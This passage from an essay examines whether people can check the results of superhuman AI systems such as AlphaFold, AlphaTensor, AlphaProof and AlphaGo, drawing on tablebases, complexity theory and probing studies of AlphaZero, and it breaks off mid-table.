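AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and *ligands*, small molecules that bind to proteins, as many drugs do. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) reduced the processing of alignments to four small blocks and replaced the structure module with a diffusion model. This model learns to recover the true positions of atoms after random noise has been added to them. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it in steps.

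Different random starts can give different structures, and the program ranks them mainly by its own confidence scores. For antibodies bound to their targets, the top-ranked predictions were still improving when Abramson and colleagues used 1,000 starts. This is search only in a loose sense, because the program draws separate samples and ranks them without building a tree as AlphaZero does.

Abramson and colleagues list several kinds of failure:

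- In 4.4% of cases on one benchmark, part of a molecule came out as its mirror image.
- Atoms sometimes overlap, and in extreme cases entire chains do.
- The program can invent an orderly structure for regions of a protein that have no fixed shape. It usually gives these regions very low confidence. Training on the predictions of an earlier AlphaFold, which drew such regions as loose ribbons, made the problem much less common.
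- It predicts a single static shape, although proteins move. The protein cereblon is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when a ligand is, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases.

The cereblon example fits what Jumper and colleagues wrote about AlphaFold 2, which they had trained to produce the structure "most likely to appear" in the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold 2 correctly arranged the amino acids around a zinc ion it could not represent, presumably because similar sites in the archive contain zinc, but this training becomes a weakness when a protein behaves differently from the archived examples.

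### Has AlphaFold 3 learned physics or patterns?

On PoseBusters V2, a standard test of ligand placement, AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (2026). The best earlier program of the same type placed 38% that accurately. A program could reach such a score by learning how atoms attract and repel one another, or by recognising proteins similar to those in its training data.

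Masters and colleagues designed a test to tell these apart. They started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. AlphaFold 3 placed the ATP within 0.2 ångströms of its measured position. The researchers then altered the amino acids that hold the ATP in place, in three ways. Changing them all to glycine, the smallest amino acid, removed nearly all the contacts. Changing them to phenylalanine, which is bulky, should have filled the pocket and left no room for the ATP. In the third version, they replaced each amino acid with a chemically dissimilar one.

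AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs all still placed ATP in the pocket after the change to glycine. After the change to phenylalanine, their predictions remained biased towards the old site, and some contained overlapping atoms. The complex of CDK2 and ATP was in the programs' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex that was not. Three of the four programs, including AlphaFold 3, again barely moved the ligand.

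They then applied the same changes to 285 complexes, using AlphaFold 3 alone. Among its high-confidence predictions for the unaltered proteins, 78% were correct. After the changes, 42% to 52% still had the ligand in its original position, depending on the type of change.

This is good evidence that AlphaFold 3 often relies on the overall look of a protein and neglects the contacts that make a ligand bind, but the evidence has limits. Nobody measured the altered proteins, so the test depends on chemical reasoning about what should happen, although that reasoning is hard to dispute for a pocket full of phenylalanine. AlphaFold 3 also has to put the ligand somewhere, even if it would not bind. It could have given such placements low confidence, but the share of ligands that stayed in place depended little on the confidence score. AlphaFold 3 does respond to some chemical changes. When Masters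 and colleagues weakened a sugar's binding to its protein by adding methyl groups one at a time, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket but kept it nearby.

Antibodies offer another way to test whether AlphaFold has learned physics or only patterns. An antibody and its target should not have evolved together in a way that leaves matching mutations in a sequence alignment, so accurate predictions might mean that the program has learned some physics. But *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 scored significantly higher on complexes that resembled something in its training data. Such resemblance may also explain high scores on familiar drug targets. In *Cross-docking and redocking reveal distinct determinants of success* (2026), AlphaFold 3 was among the best programs at placing ligands in protein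 structures taken from other complexes, but 56 of the 69 test complexes for one target, and 19 of the 22 for another, had been available for its training.

The models can still be useful for new molecules. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) recounts that researchers looking for unidentified ligands found about as many, and of similar quality, with AlphaFold 2's structures as with experimental ones. The most likely explanation for these results is that the AlphaFold programs have learned some general regularities along with many patterns specific to known structures.

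The balance between the two affects how far anyone should trust the programs on unfamiliar proteins, but not where their competence came from. Even if AlphaFold 3 had learned perfect physics, it would have learned it by predicting structures that people had measured and recorded.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev turned algorithm design into a game

AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program from 2022, is much more closely related to AlphaZero. It looks for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The usual method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. Applying his method twice, first to blocks and then within each block, takes $7^2 = 49$ multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices.

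Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, used the fact that every such method corresponds to a way of writing a certain object as a sum:

$$\mathcal{T}_n=\sum_{r=1}^{R}u^{(r)}\otimes v^{(r)}\otimes w^{(r)}.$$

The object $\mathcal{T}_n$ is a three-dimensional grid of zeros and ones that records which products of entries contribute to which entry of the answer when multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. Each term in the sum stands for one multiplication. The lists of numbers $u$ and $v$ specify how to combine the entries of the two matrices before multiplying, and $w$ specifies which entries of the answer the product contributes to. A sum with fewer terms therefore gives a method with fewer multiplications.

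Fawzi and colleagues turned this into a game in which the player starts with $\mathcal{T}_n$ and subtracts one term per move. The player loses a point for each move and aims to reach a grid of zeros. Reaching it in $R$ moves gives a correct method with $R$ multiplications. There are usually more than $10^{12}$ possible moves at each turn, compared with hundreds in Go, so AlphaTensor's network proposes a sample of moves instead of rating every one. A tree search then explores them, and the network learns from the finished games. The game has only one player, so this is not self-play in the strict sense.

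AlphaTensor also learned from demonstrations, but a program generated them. Although breaking a grid down into few terms is hard, a program can easily add up random terms to make any number of grids with known solutions. Training on both these examples and the game worked much better than training on either alone.

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in about 50 years. It is valid only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and $1+1=0$. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor needed 76 multiplications instead of 80 to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one. It also rediscovered Strassen's method without having seen it.

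AlphaDev applied the same approach to sorting. Programs that sort long lists repeatedly call short routines that sort three, four or five items, so saving even one instruction is worthwhile. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each move adds one processor instruction to a program. A neural network and a tree search choose the instruction. The score depends on whether the program sorts a set of test sequences correctly, and on either its length or its measured running time.

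AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version. Its routine for five items has 42, compared with 46, and its routine for four items is the same length as the human version. Maintainers of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, added the new routines to its standard C++ library.

At one point, the human routine computed $\min(A,B,C)$, the smallest of three values, after an earlier step had already ensured that $B \le C$. Since $\min(A,B)$ gives the same answer there, AlphaDev's version leaves out an instruction. Experts had overlooked this simple saving in code they had already optimised heavily.

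### In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes the candidates

FunSearch looks for programs too, but its proposals come from a language model. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used Codey, a Google model that had learned from a large amount of text and computer code. They did not train it any further. A person supplies a function that scores solutions and usually also a program skeleton with one important part missing. FunSearch then repeats a cycle:

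1. It picks two of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt, in order of score.
2. The language model writes a new version of the missing part.
3. The scoring function runs the resulting program. Programs that fail or give invalid answers are thrown away, and the rest go into the collection with their scores.

FunSearch divides its collection of programs into separate groups so that a single early success doesn't take over. It periodically empties the worst half of the groups and restarts them with the best programs from the others. A typical run used about a million proposals from the model.

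FunSearch's headline result concerns *cap sets*. These are collections of points, each described by $n$ numbers that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to $n = 6$. The human-written skeleton of the program adds points one at a time in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line, and FunSearch looked for the function that sets the priorities. For $n = 8$, it found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known for that $n$.

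Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that the model did not simply retrieve its result from its training data, because the result beat the best one known. This is convincing for the cap set itself, but the model learned to write sensible programs from human code, and without that ability the search would have had little to select from. The choice of model made little difference, as long as the model had learned from enough code. So the model seems to have contributed general programming skill, which the scoring function and repeated selection turned into a discovery.

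AlphaEvolve extends this method from a single function to longer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve* as a coding agent for open scientific problems. Several language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the evaluator.

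AlphaEvolve also worked on matrix multiplication, starting from a minimal code skeleton. It redesigned much of an optimisation procedure in 15 rounds of changes, and that procedure then found the multiplication methods (Google DeepMind, 2025). One of them multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method. AlphaTensor's method uses 47, but it works only modulo 2. *AlphaEvolve* lists improvements to 14 matrix multiplication algorithms and claims to go beyond AlphaTensor, which DeepMind had built specially for the task.

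The method doesn't seem to need DeepMind's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The method still needs a good deal of human guidance. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months adjusting their problem descriptions and scoring before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions, because they kept finding constraints they had not thought to state.

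### AlphaProof started from human text and then learned from its own proofs

AlphaProof combines the training methods of language models and AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean as a series of *tactics*, short commands that transform what remains to be proved. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network in three stages, which they describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

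1. The network learned to predict the next word or symbol in about 300 billion tokens (word pieces) of code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. It then tried to prove or disprove statements, using a tree search, and learned from the attempts that Lean confirmed.

The third stage needed a supply of problems because each theorem is a new starting point, whereas every game of Go begins from the same empty board. People had written relatively few problems in Lean, so a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million formal ones. It produced many different translations of each problem, and some may have distorted the original. This did little harm, since a mistranslated statement is still something to prove or disprove.

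AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. When a proof splits into parts that all have to succeed, only the longest part counts. If three parts need 4, 7 and 5 more tactics, the value is −7 rather than −16. Hubert and colleagues point out that this encourages the program to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before trying the original again. The table shows how this training and longer searches affected its success on past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The computing budgets are averages on Google's specialised chips.

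| Computing per problem | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Search for 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% |
| Search for 12 chip-hours | 43.7% |
| Training on variants for 500 chip-days | 58.3% |

AlphaProof's network must have contained a good deal of the skill, because the final version solved about 30% of the olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations. Much of this skill came from the third stage of training, since earlier versions could not solve as many problems even with far more search.

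At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. It spent two to three days on each. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

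### Which systems support the claim?

| System | Human demonstrations | Measured data | Rules and search | Pretrained text | Competence not latent in human data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | none | none | rules of the game; tree search | none | fully |
| AlphaFold 2 and 3 | none | protein structures and sequences | no game; ranking of a few to 1,000 predictions | none | not at all |
| AlphaTensor | none; a program made its examples | none | exact arithmetic; tree search | none | fully |
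| AlphaDev | none | running times, for some routines | correctness tests; tree search | none | fully |
| FunSearch | program skeleton | none | scoring function; repeated selection | text and code | partly |
| AlphaEvolve | starting program | depends on the task | scoring function; repeated selection | text and code | partly |
| AlphaProof | 300,000 proof steps | none | Lean; tree search | mathematics and code | partly |

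AlphaFold may be the most surprising entry. It learned entirely by predicting data that people had recorded, so its competence was latent in human data as defined here, yet no person can do what it does. A system can therefore surpass people just by predicting what they have recorded. An overseer may be unable to judge such a system's output by eye, even though none of its competence came from self-play. The elicitation and decomposition assumptions can become less reliable here too.

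AlphaTensor and AlphaDev support the claim in the same way as AlphaZero. Neither learned from human algorithms, and both improved on the best ones that people had found. But their success proves only that human data was unnecessary. AlphaEvolve used language models that had learned from human text, and with search and a reliable score, it improved on AlphaTensor's results on the same problem. The human record contained much of the skill needed to look for algorithms that people had not yet found.

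This is why FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof count as partial support. In the first two, language models learned from human text how to propose programs, and selecting those programs by score produced the results that went beyond that text. AlphaProof is a stronger case because its network itself improved by learning from verified attempts, though Hubert and colleagues call pretraining on text an essential foundation for this. The partial cases are probably the better guide for forecasts about general systems, because AlphaEvolve, which can take on the widest range of problems of any system in the table, depends on models that learned from human text.

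## Which parts of a superhuman result can a person check?

A laboratory can check AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's shape by measuring the protein, and anyone who knows the rules of Go can count the score at the end of AlphaGo's game. Nobody can tell just by looking whether the prediction is correct or whether AlphaGo's strangest move was a good one. The argument against the two oversight methods relies on the premise that people cannot check the steps by which such systems reach their results. How far that is true, and how much it matters, depends on what the overseer wants to know. An overseer can check the final outcome, check a single step, or look for a certificate that verifies the result without repeating the search. The overseer may also want to know whether a person can explain why the result works. A good test of an explanation is whether someone can use it on new cases, for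 example to find the right move in an unfamiliar position.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Move 37 on 10 March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. The move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the edge, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth. Go players learn to place stones on the third and fourth lines early in a game. A shoulder hit on the fifth line gives the opponent a lot of territory near the edge, and players usually consider what it gains in return too small.

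One commentator on the match said he had thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, had been advising DeepMind for months and knew the program's play better than almost anyone. He said, "It's not a human move." The move puzzled him at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. Lee had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but he told Google DeepMind that this move changed his mind and that the program was surely creative. So experts could see some merit in the move, but none could show at the time that it was better than a more ordinary one.

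AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose Move 37, according to a comment by Fan published by Google Arts & Culture. This estimate came from the network trained to predict human moves. With 36 stones already played, about 325 points were empty, so a random choice among them would have had about a 1 in 325 chance of being Move 37, roughly 30 times the network's estimate for a human player. The estimate does not measure how good the move was. AlphaGo played it because the search, which also used what the program had learned from self-play, rated the resulting positions highly. An overseer who graded moves by their resemblance to expert play would have ranked Move 37 near the bottom.

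Nobody disputed who won. Lee resigned, and if he had played on, anyone could have counted the score under the match rules. Those rules gave White 7.5 extra points to make up for moving second, and the half point ruled out a draw.

The win is only weak evidence that Move 37 was a good move. AlphaGo won four of the five games in the match and might well have won this one with a conventional move, though Leike and colleagues write that Move 37 turned the game in its favour. Working out which moves led to a win is called *credit assignment*. To do this for Move 37 from results alone, someone would have to play many games from that position, some with the move and some with the best alternative. Even then, the answer would hold only for players of the same strength as those in the test games.

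Leike and colleagues would leave this problem to the training algorithm and have the user judge only outcomes. This suits Go, where the only purpose of a move is to help win the game. It is less suitable for tasks in which a step can do harm that does not show up in the outcome.

### Why a move is harder to check than a result

A person who says that a move wins is making a claim about every possible reply. Let $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ be the opponent's replies and $m_2, m_3, \ldots$ the player's own later moves. The claim is then

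$$\forall r_1\ \exists m_2\ \forall r_2\ \exists m_3\ \cdots\ \text{the player wins}.$$

A move wins if the player has an answer to every reply the opponent can make, then to every reply after that, and so on until the player wins. A single winning line of play does not prove this, because the opponent can depart from the line at any point. By contrast, one example of a round trip through a network is enough to prove that such a trip exists.

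A complete proof by enumeration must include an answer to every possible reply. In Go, with about 250 legal replies each time, ten replies in a row give $250^{10}$ sequences, or roughly $10^{24}$. In chess, with about 35, they give about $3 \times 10^{15}$. Many sequences lead to the same position, which reduces the work, but the rest is still far more than a person could read. Proving that a move is the *best* can take even more work, because the checker may also have to show that no alternative leads to a better result. Debate tries to avoid the enumeration by following a single disputed line.

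### What complexity theory shows about chess and Go

Complexity theorists study how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. Standard chess has a fixed 8 × 8 board, so they generalise the game to an $n \times n$ board with more pieces and ask how hard it is to decide who wins from a given position.

*Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, a discussion on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, points out that generalised chess is *EXPTIME-complete*. This means that it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve in time exponential in the size of the input. Some of these problems provably require exponential time, so no algorithm can decide generalised chess in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the board's size.

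The result assumes rules that let a game go on indefinitely. In ordinary chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If the generalised game keeps this rule, its length is limited and the problem falls into PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE also take more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

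Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved that Go on an $n \times n$ board is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. J. M. Robson later proved that the game is EXPTIME-complete under a common version of the *ko* rule, which stops a player from repeating the position by immediately recapturing a single stone.

These theorems make it unlikely that every winning position in generalised chess has a short certificate, but they do not rule it out. If every one did, all of EXPTIME would lie inside NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a program can check quickly. Few complexity theorists believe that EXPTIME lies inside NP, though the question is open.

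The theorems also have very little bearing on a 19 × 19 board. A board of fixed size has a finite number of positions, so a large enough table could list the best move for each of them. Nobody could build that table for Go, but because it exists in principle, no theorem about growing boards can set a minimum difficulty for this one. The theorems concern the hardest positions on ever larger boards, and the positions that arise in real games could be easier. The mailing-list contributor takes the chess theorem as "prima facie evidence" that a hard core of tactics will always resist simple analysis, and it seems to be no stronger evidence than that.

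The computer scientist Aviezri Fraenkel argues that the number of possible moves does not explain why chess is hard either. His example is nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim with a moderate number of counters has more possible moves than chess, yet it has a very easy winning strategy.

The strategy is to write the size of each heap in binary, count the ones in each column, and move so that every count is even. Heaps of 3, 5 and 7 are 011, 101 and 111, which gives two ones in the left column, two in the middle and three on the right. Taking one counter from the heap of 7 leaves 110 and makes every count even. The opponent's next move changes exactly one heap, so it makes at least one count odd, and the player can always make them all even again. When no counters are left, every count is zero,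 which is even, so this player takes the last counter.

That short argument covers every reply in every game of nim, and anyone who knows it can check a perfect nim program's move in a few seconds. So a claim about all possible replies is hard to check only when no such argument is available, and people don't have one for most positions in chess and Go.

### Perfect play that nobody can explain

In chess endings with few pieces, people can know the right move for certain without knowing why it is right. An *endgame tablebase* lists every position with a particular set of pieces and records, for each one, the result of perfect play by both sides. Many tablebases also record how long a win takes.

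A program builds the table backwards. To find White's wins, it starts with all the positions in which Black is checkmated. It then marks the positions where White can move into one of these, then the positions where every move by Black leads to a marked position, and so on until it finds nothing new to mark. If $D(s)$ is the number of single moves from position $s$ to mate, the program computes

$$D(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if Black is checkmated,}\\ 1+\min_{s'}D(s') & \text{if White is to move,}\\ 1+\max_{s'}D(s') & \text{if Black is to move,}\end{cases}$$

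where $s'$ ranges over the positions one move away, and $D$ is infinite for positions that White cannot win. The minimum and maximum do the work of "there is an answer" and "for every reply". The table settles the long chain of quantifiers by working through all of it.

Even with few pieces, this takes a great deal of computing. The tables for seven pieces, including the two kings, cover about 424 trillion positions. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that Bojun Guo generated them in five months on two machines, one of which could run 384 threads at once.

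The longest forced mate found with seven pieces takes 549 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). Marc Bourzutschky examined all the eight-piece endings without pawns and found a maximum of 584, though many people had expected more than 1,000 with eight pieces. The 549 and 584 figures may not be directly comparable, because Bourzutschky prefers to count moves until a capture or a pawn promotion reduces the position to a simpler win.

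The longest win with six pieces takes 262 moves, in an ending where White has a rook and a knight against two knights. After both sides have made eight perfect moves, White can keep the win only by moving the rook to h7. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* invites readers to write down five candidate moves and see whether the right one is among them. The article suggests that a few decades of intense work might be enough to understand the ending. Chess writers say that grandmasters understand such moves no better than beginners do, and positions 100 moves apart in the 549-move win can look equally far from mate.

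The outcome of such a win is easy to check, since the game ends in checkmate. A person with the table can easily check a single move too. If White has a mate in 262, the right move must leave Black with no reply that holds out for more than 261 further moves, and the person could look up each reply. But they would have to trust the entries for those replies, which depend on other entries, and so on until mate. A separate program can test the whole table for consistency in this way. The table proves the win, but at 17.8 billion positions it is far too long for a person to check.

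Nobody can read through the tree of moves and replies, which is the only explanation anyone has for the 262-move win. It therefore doesn't make the bare answer "White wins" easier to check, although Leike and colleagues would expect an explanation to do so. The ending also shows a gap in the decomposition assumption. The task splits completely into steps that a child who knows the rules could judge, such as whether a move is legal or a king is in checkmate, but there are far too many steps for people to check.

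However, perfect play isn't always this obscure. The ending with two knights against a pawn can take 115 moves to win, yet according to ChessBase, the tablebases confirmed much of what Alexey Troitsky and André Chéron had worked out by hand. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes how the young Peter Leko, later a grandmaster, failed to win a four-piece ending against a computer, worked out the strategy that night, and played it without a mistake the next morning. Guy Haworth, who catalogues record endings, thinks that even the longest ones can "perhaps" be explained by chess principles. Few people have had much reason to try, since these endings almost never occur in real games. There is therefore good evidence that nobody understands the longest wins now, but it doesn't show that no explanation exists.

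### How to confirm a matrix multiplication method by hand

A person can check Strassen's seven-multiplication method for 2 × 2 matrices by hand. Let $a_{ij}$ be the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the first matrix, and $b_{ij}$ the same for the second. By definition, the top-left entry of the product is

$$c_{11}=a_{11}b_{11}+a_{12}b_{21}.$$

Strassen gets this entry from four of his seven multiplications:

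$$\begin{aligned}
P_1&=(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}), & P_2&=a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}),\\
P_3&=(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}, & P_4&=(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22}).
\end{aligned}$$

His formula is $c_{11}=P_1+P_2-P_3+P_4$. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\begin{aligned}
P_1&=a_{11}b_{11}+a_{11}b_{22}+a_{22}b_{11}+a_{22}b_{22},\\
P_2&=a_{22}b_{21}-a_{22}b_{11},\\
-P_3&=-a_{11}b_{22}-a_{12}b_{22},\\
P_4&=a_{12}b_{21}+a_{12}b_{22}-a_{22}b_{21}-a_{22}b_{22}.
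\end{aligned}$$

Ten of the twelve terms on the right cancel in pairs. For example, $a_{11}b_{22}$ appears with a plus sign in the first line and a minus sign in the third. The two that remain are $a_{11}b_{11}$ and $a_{12}b_{21}$, as required. A person can check the other three entries the same way.

Checking Strassen's formulas requires only school algebra, and the check doesn't depend on how he found them or how many others he tried and abandoned. The list of seven multiplications, with instructions for combining them, is a certificate.

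AlphaTensor's methods come in the same form, so the same check works for them. Its 47-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices is correct if 47 simple terms add up to a specific grid of 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 zeros and ones. To check one cell, a person multiplies three numbers for each of the 47 terms and adds up the results. Since the method works modulo 2, the total should be even if the cell is zero and odd if it is one. This requires no knowledge of AlphaTensor's search. A computer can check all 4,096 cells in a fraction of a second, and a patient person could do it with pencil and paper.

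The cap set that FunSearch found is almost as simple to confirm. Any two points determine a third that completes a line, so a checker goes through the 130,816 pairs among the 512 points and makes sure that the third point is never in the set. AlphaDev's sorting routines only compare and move values, so their behaviour depends only on the order of the values. Five values can come in 541 orders, counting ties, and a program can try them all.

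These checks confirm that a result is correct, but not that it is the best possible. Mathematicians have proved that multiplying 2 × 2 matrices takes at least seven multiplications, but that required a separate argument about every possible method. Proving that 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2 need at least 47 would also mean ruling out every alternative, much like proving that a chess move is best. AlphaTensor's discovery is easy to check partly because it shows only that 47 multiplications are enough.

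Checking that a result is correct also doesn't explain much. Someone who has confirmed that ten terms cancel in Strassen's formula knows that it works, but could not use that knowledge to find a method for 3 × 3 matrices. AlphaDev's removal of an instruction from a sorting routine is easier to explain, and a programmer who sees why the instruction was unnecessary could look for the same waste in other code.

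### A predicted protein can be checked, at a cost

A protein structure predicted by AlphaFold can be checked definitively by measuring the protein, but it comes with no certificate. The measurement takes about as much work as finding the structure without a prediction, so the assumption that outcomes are easier to evaluate than to produce largely fails for a single predicted structure.

Easier checks can only reject a prediction. A program can detect overlapping atoms or mirror-image parts, but a structure without these errors can still be wrong. AlphaFold's confidence score is also a prediction, and it was little help in identifying the misplaced ligands in the tests by Masters and colleagues.

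Biologists trust most predictions of protein structure because experiments have confirmed similar ones. Tests against newly measured structures checked a sample of predictions, and the results support confidence in a very large number that nobody has measured, but only for proteins similar to those in the sample. Sampling provides the least assurance on unfamiliar cases, where a superhuman system is often most useful.

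### The systems compared

The premise that people cannot check the steps is therefore true of Move 37 and the longest chess endings, but people can check everything about a matrix multiplication method that matters to someone who wants to use it. An overseer who only cares who wins also has little need to judge individual moves. Oversight is difficult when the outcome is slow to arrive, expensive to measure or incomplete, and there is no certificate to replace it. This is partly true of AlphaFold's predictions, and much more so of the economic policies that Christiano and colleagues describe as beyond human scale.

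The last row of the table refers to proofs in Lean, where a program checks each inference but people must still check that the formal statement means what they intended.

| System and result | Is the outcome right? | Is each step right? | Is there a certificate? | Can a person explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, game with Move 37 | yes, by counting the score | not for Move 37 when it was played | for the win, the game record; for the move, none | partly |
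| Tablebase, 262-move win | yes, by playing to checkmate | only by trusting the table | only the table, with 17.8 billion positions | no |
| AlphaTensor, 47 multiplications | yes, by arithmetic | yes, by arithmetic | yes, the list of multiplications | the check gives no explanation |
| FunSearch, 512-point cap set | yes, by testing pairs | not needed | yes, the list of points | the check gives no explanation |
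| AlphaDev, five-item sort | yes, by trying every order | yes, by following the instructions | yes, the routine itself | the shortcut in the three-value comparison, yes |
| AlphaFold, predicted structure | yes, by experiment, at a high cost | no | no, only a confidence score | partly, from patterns in related proteins |
| AlphaProof, formal proof | yes, if the formal statement is right | yes, by a program | yes, the proof | depends on the proof |

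## What do people find when they study a superhuman player?

Nobody could show during the match that Move 37 was good, but players have since had years to study programs like AlphaGo, and researchers can examine the networks directly. They have recovered some of the knowledge encoded in these programs and may have taught a little of it to grandmasters. They have also found a kind of position that one of the strongest Go programs evaluates so badly that it makes blunders a human amateur would avoid.

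### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Networks that learn from human text or labelled photographs often represent things that people have names for, perhaps only because people supplied the data. AlphaZero is a better test of whether networks learn human concepts on their own, because it never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in its network using *probes*, which are small models trained to predict a fact about the input from a network's internal activity.

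For any chess position, each of the 20 main layers of AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. McGrath and colleagues chose concepts that a program can compute for any position, such as how mobile a player's pieces are or whether the player still has both bishops. Many came from the formula that Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. For numerical concepts, they fitted a weighted sum of one layer's activations to the concept's value:

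$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^{\top}z_n+b-c_n\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1+|b|\right).$$

Here $z_n$ is the list of activations for position $n$, and $c_n$ is the concept's value there. The penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, pushes most of the weights to zero. The probe is kept simple because a powerful one could compute the concept itself, whereas a weighted sum of a few activations can only read off what the network has already computed. As controls, McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw description of the board and to random numbers unrelated to the positions.

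They scored the probes on new positions, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards, once AlphaZero had done 64,000 of its million training steps. Probes began to detect many other concepts at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave very similar results. A probe could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead without its search.

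The probe's mistakes included 12 positions where it rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish's formula did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. AlphaZero's network has to account for such captures, but Stockfish's formula can ignore them because Stockfish's search follows exchanges of pieces to the end.

The probes for several concepts, mostly about pawns, scored close to zero. Even a high score shows only a correlation, because the network might represent something that usually accompanies the concept, or represent the concept without using it to choose moves. Still, the results weaken the worry that a network trained only by self-play would share no concepts with people.

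### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, wanted concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, so they started from its search. In any position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. They assumed that some concept explains the preference and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that separates the two:

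$$\min\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every }t.$$

The activations $z_t^{+}$ come from the position $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ from the same depth in a rejected line. The concept must therefore be at least as strong at every depth of the preferred line as at the same depth of the rejected line. Reversing the inequality finds plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

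This produces many directions, most of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, rated different moves as best. They then applied two filters.

The first step tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on the final version's choices in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. If the concept was useful, this training should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

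The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The filter measured novelty as a statistical property of activations, so a concept could pass and still be familiar to a strong player.

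Four grandmasters took the final test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues published the scores as percentages, without names, and the puzzle counts below are calculated from those percentages.

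| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
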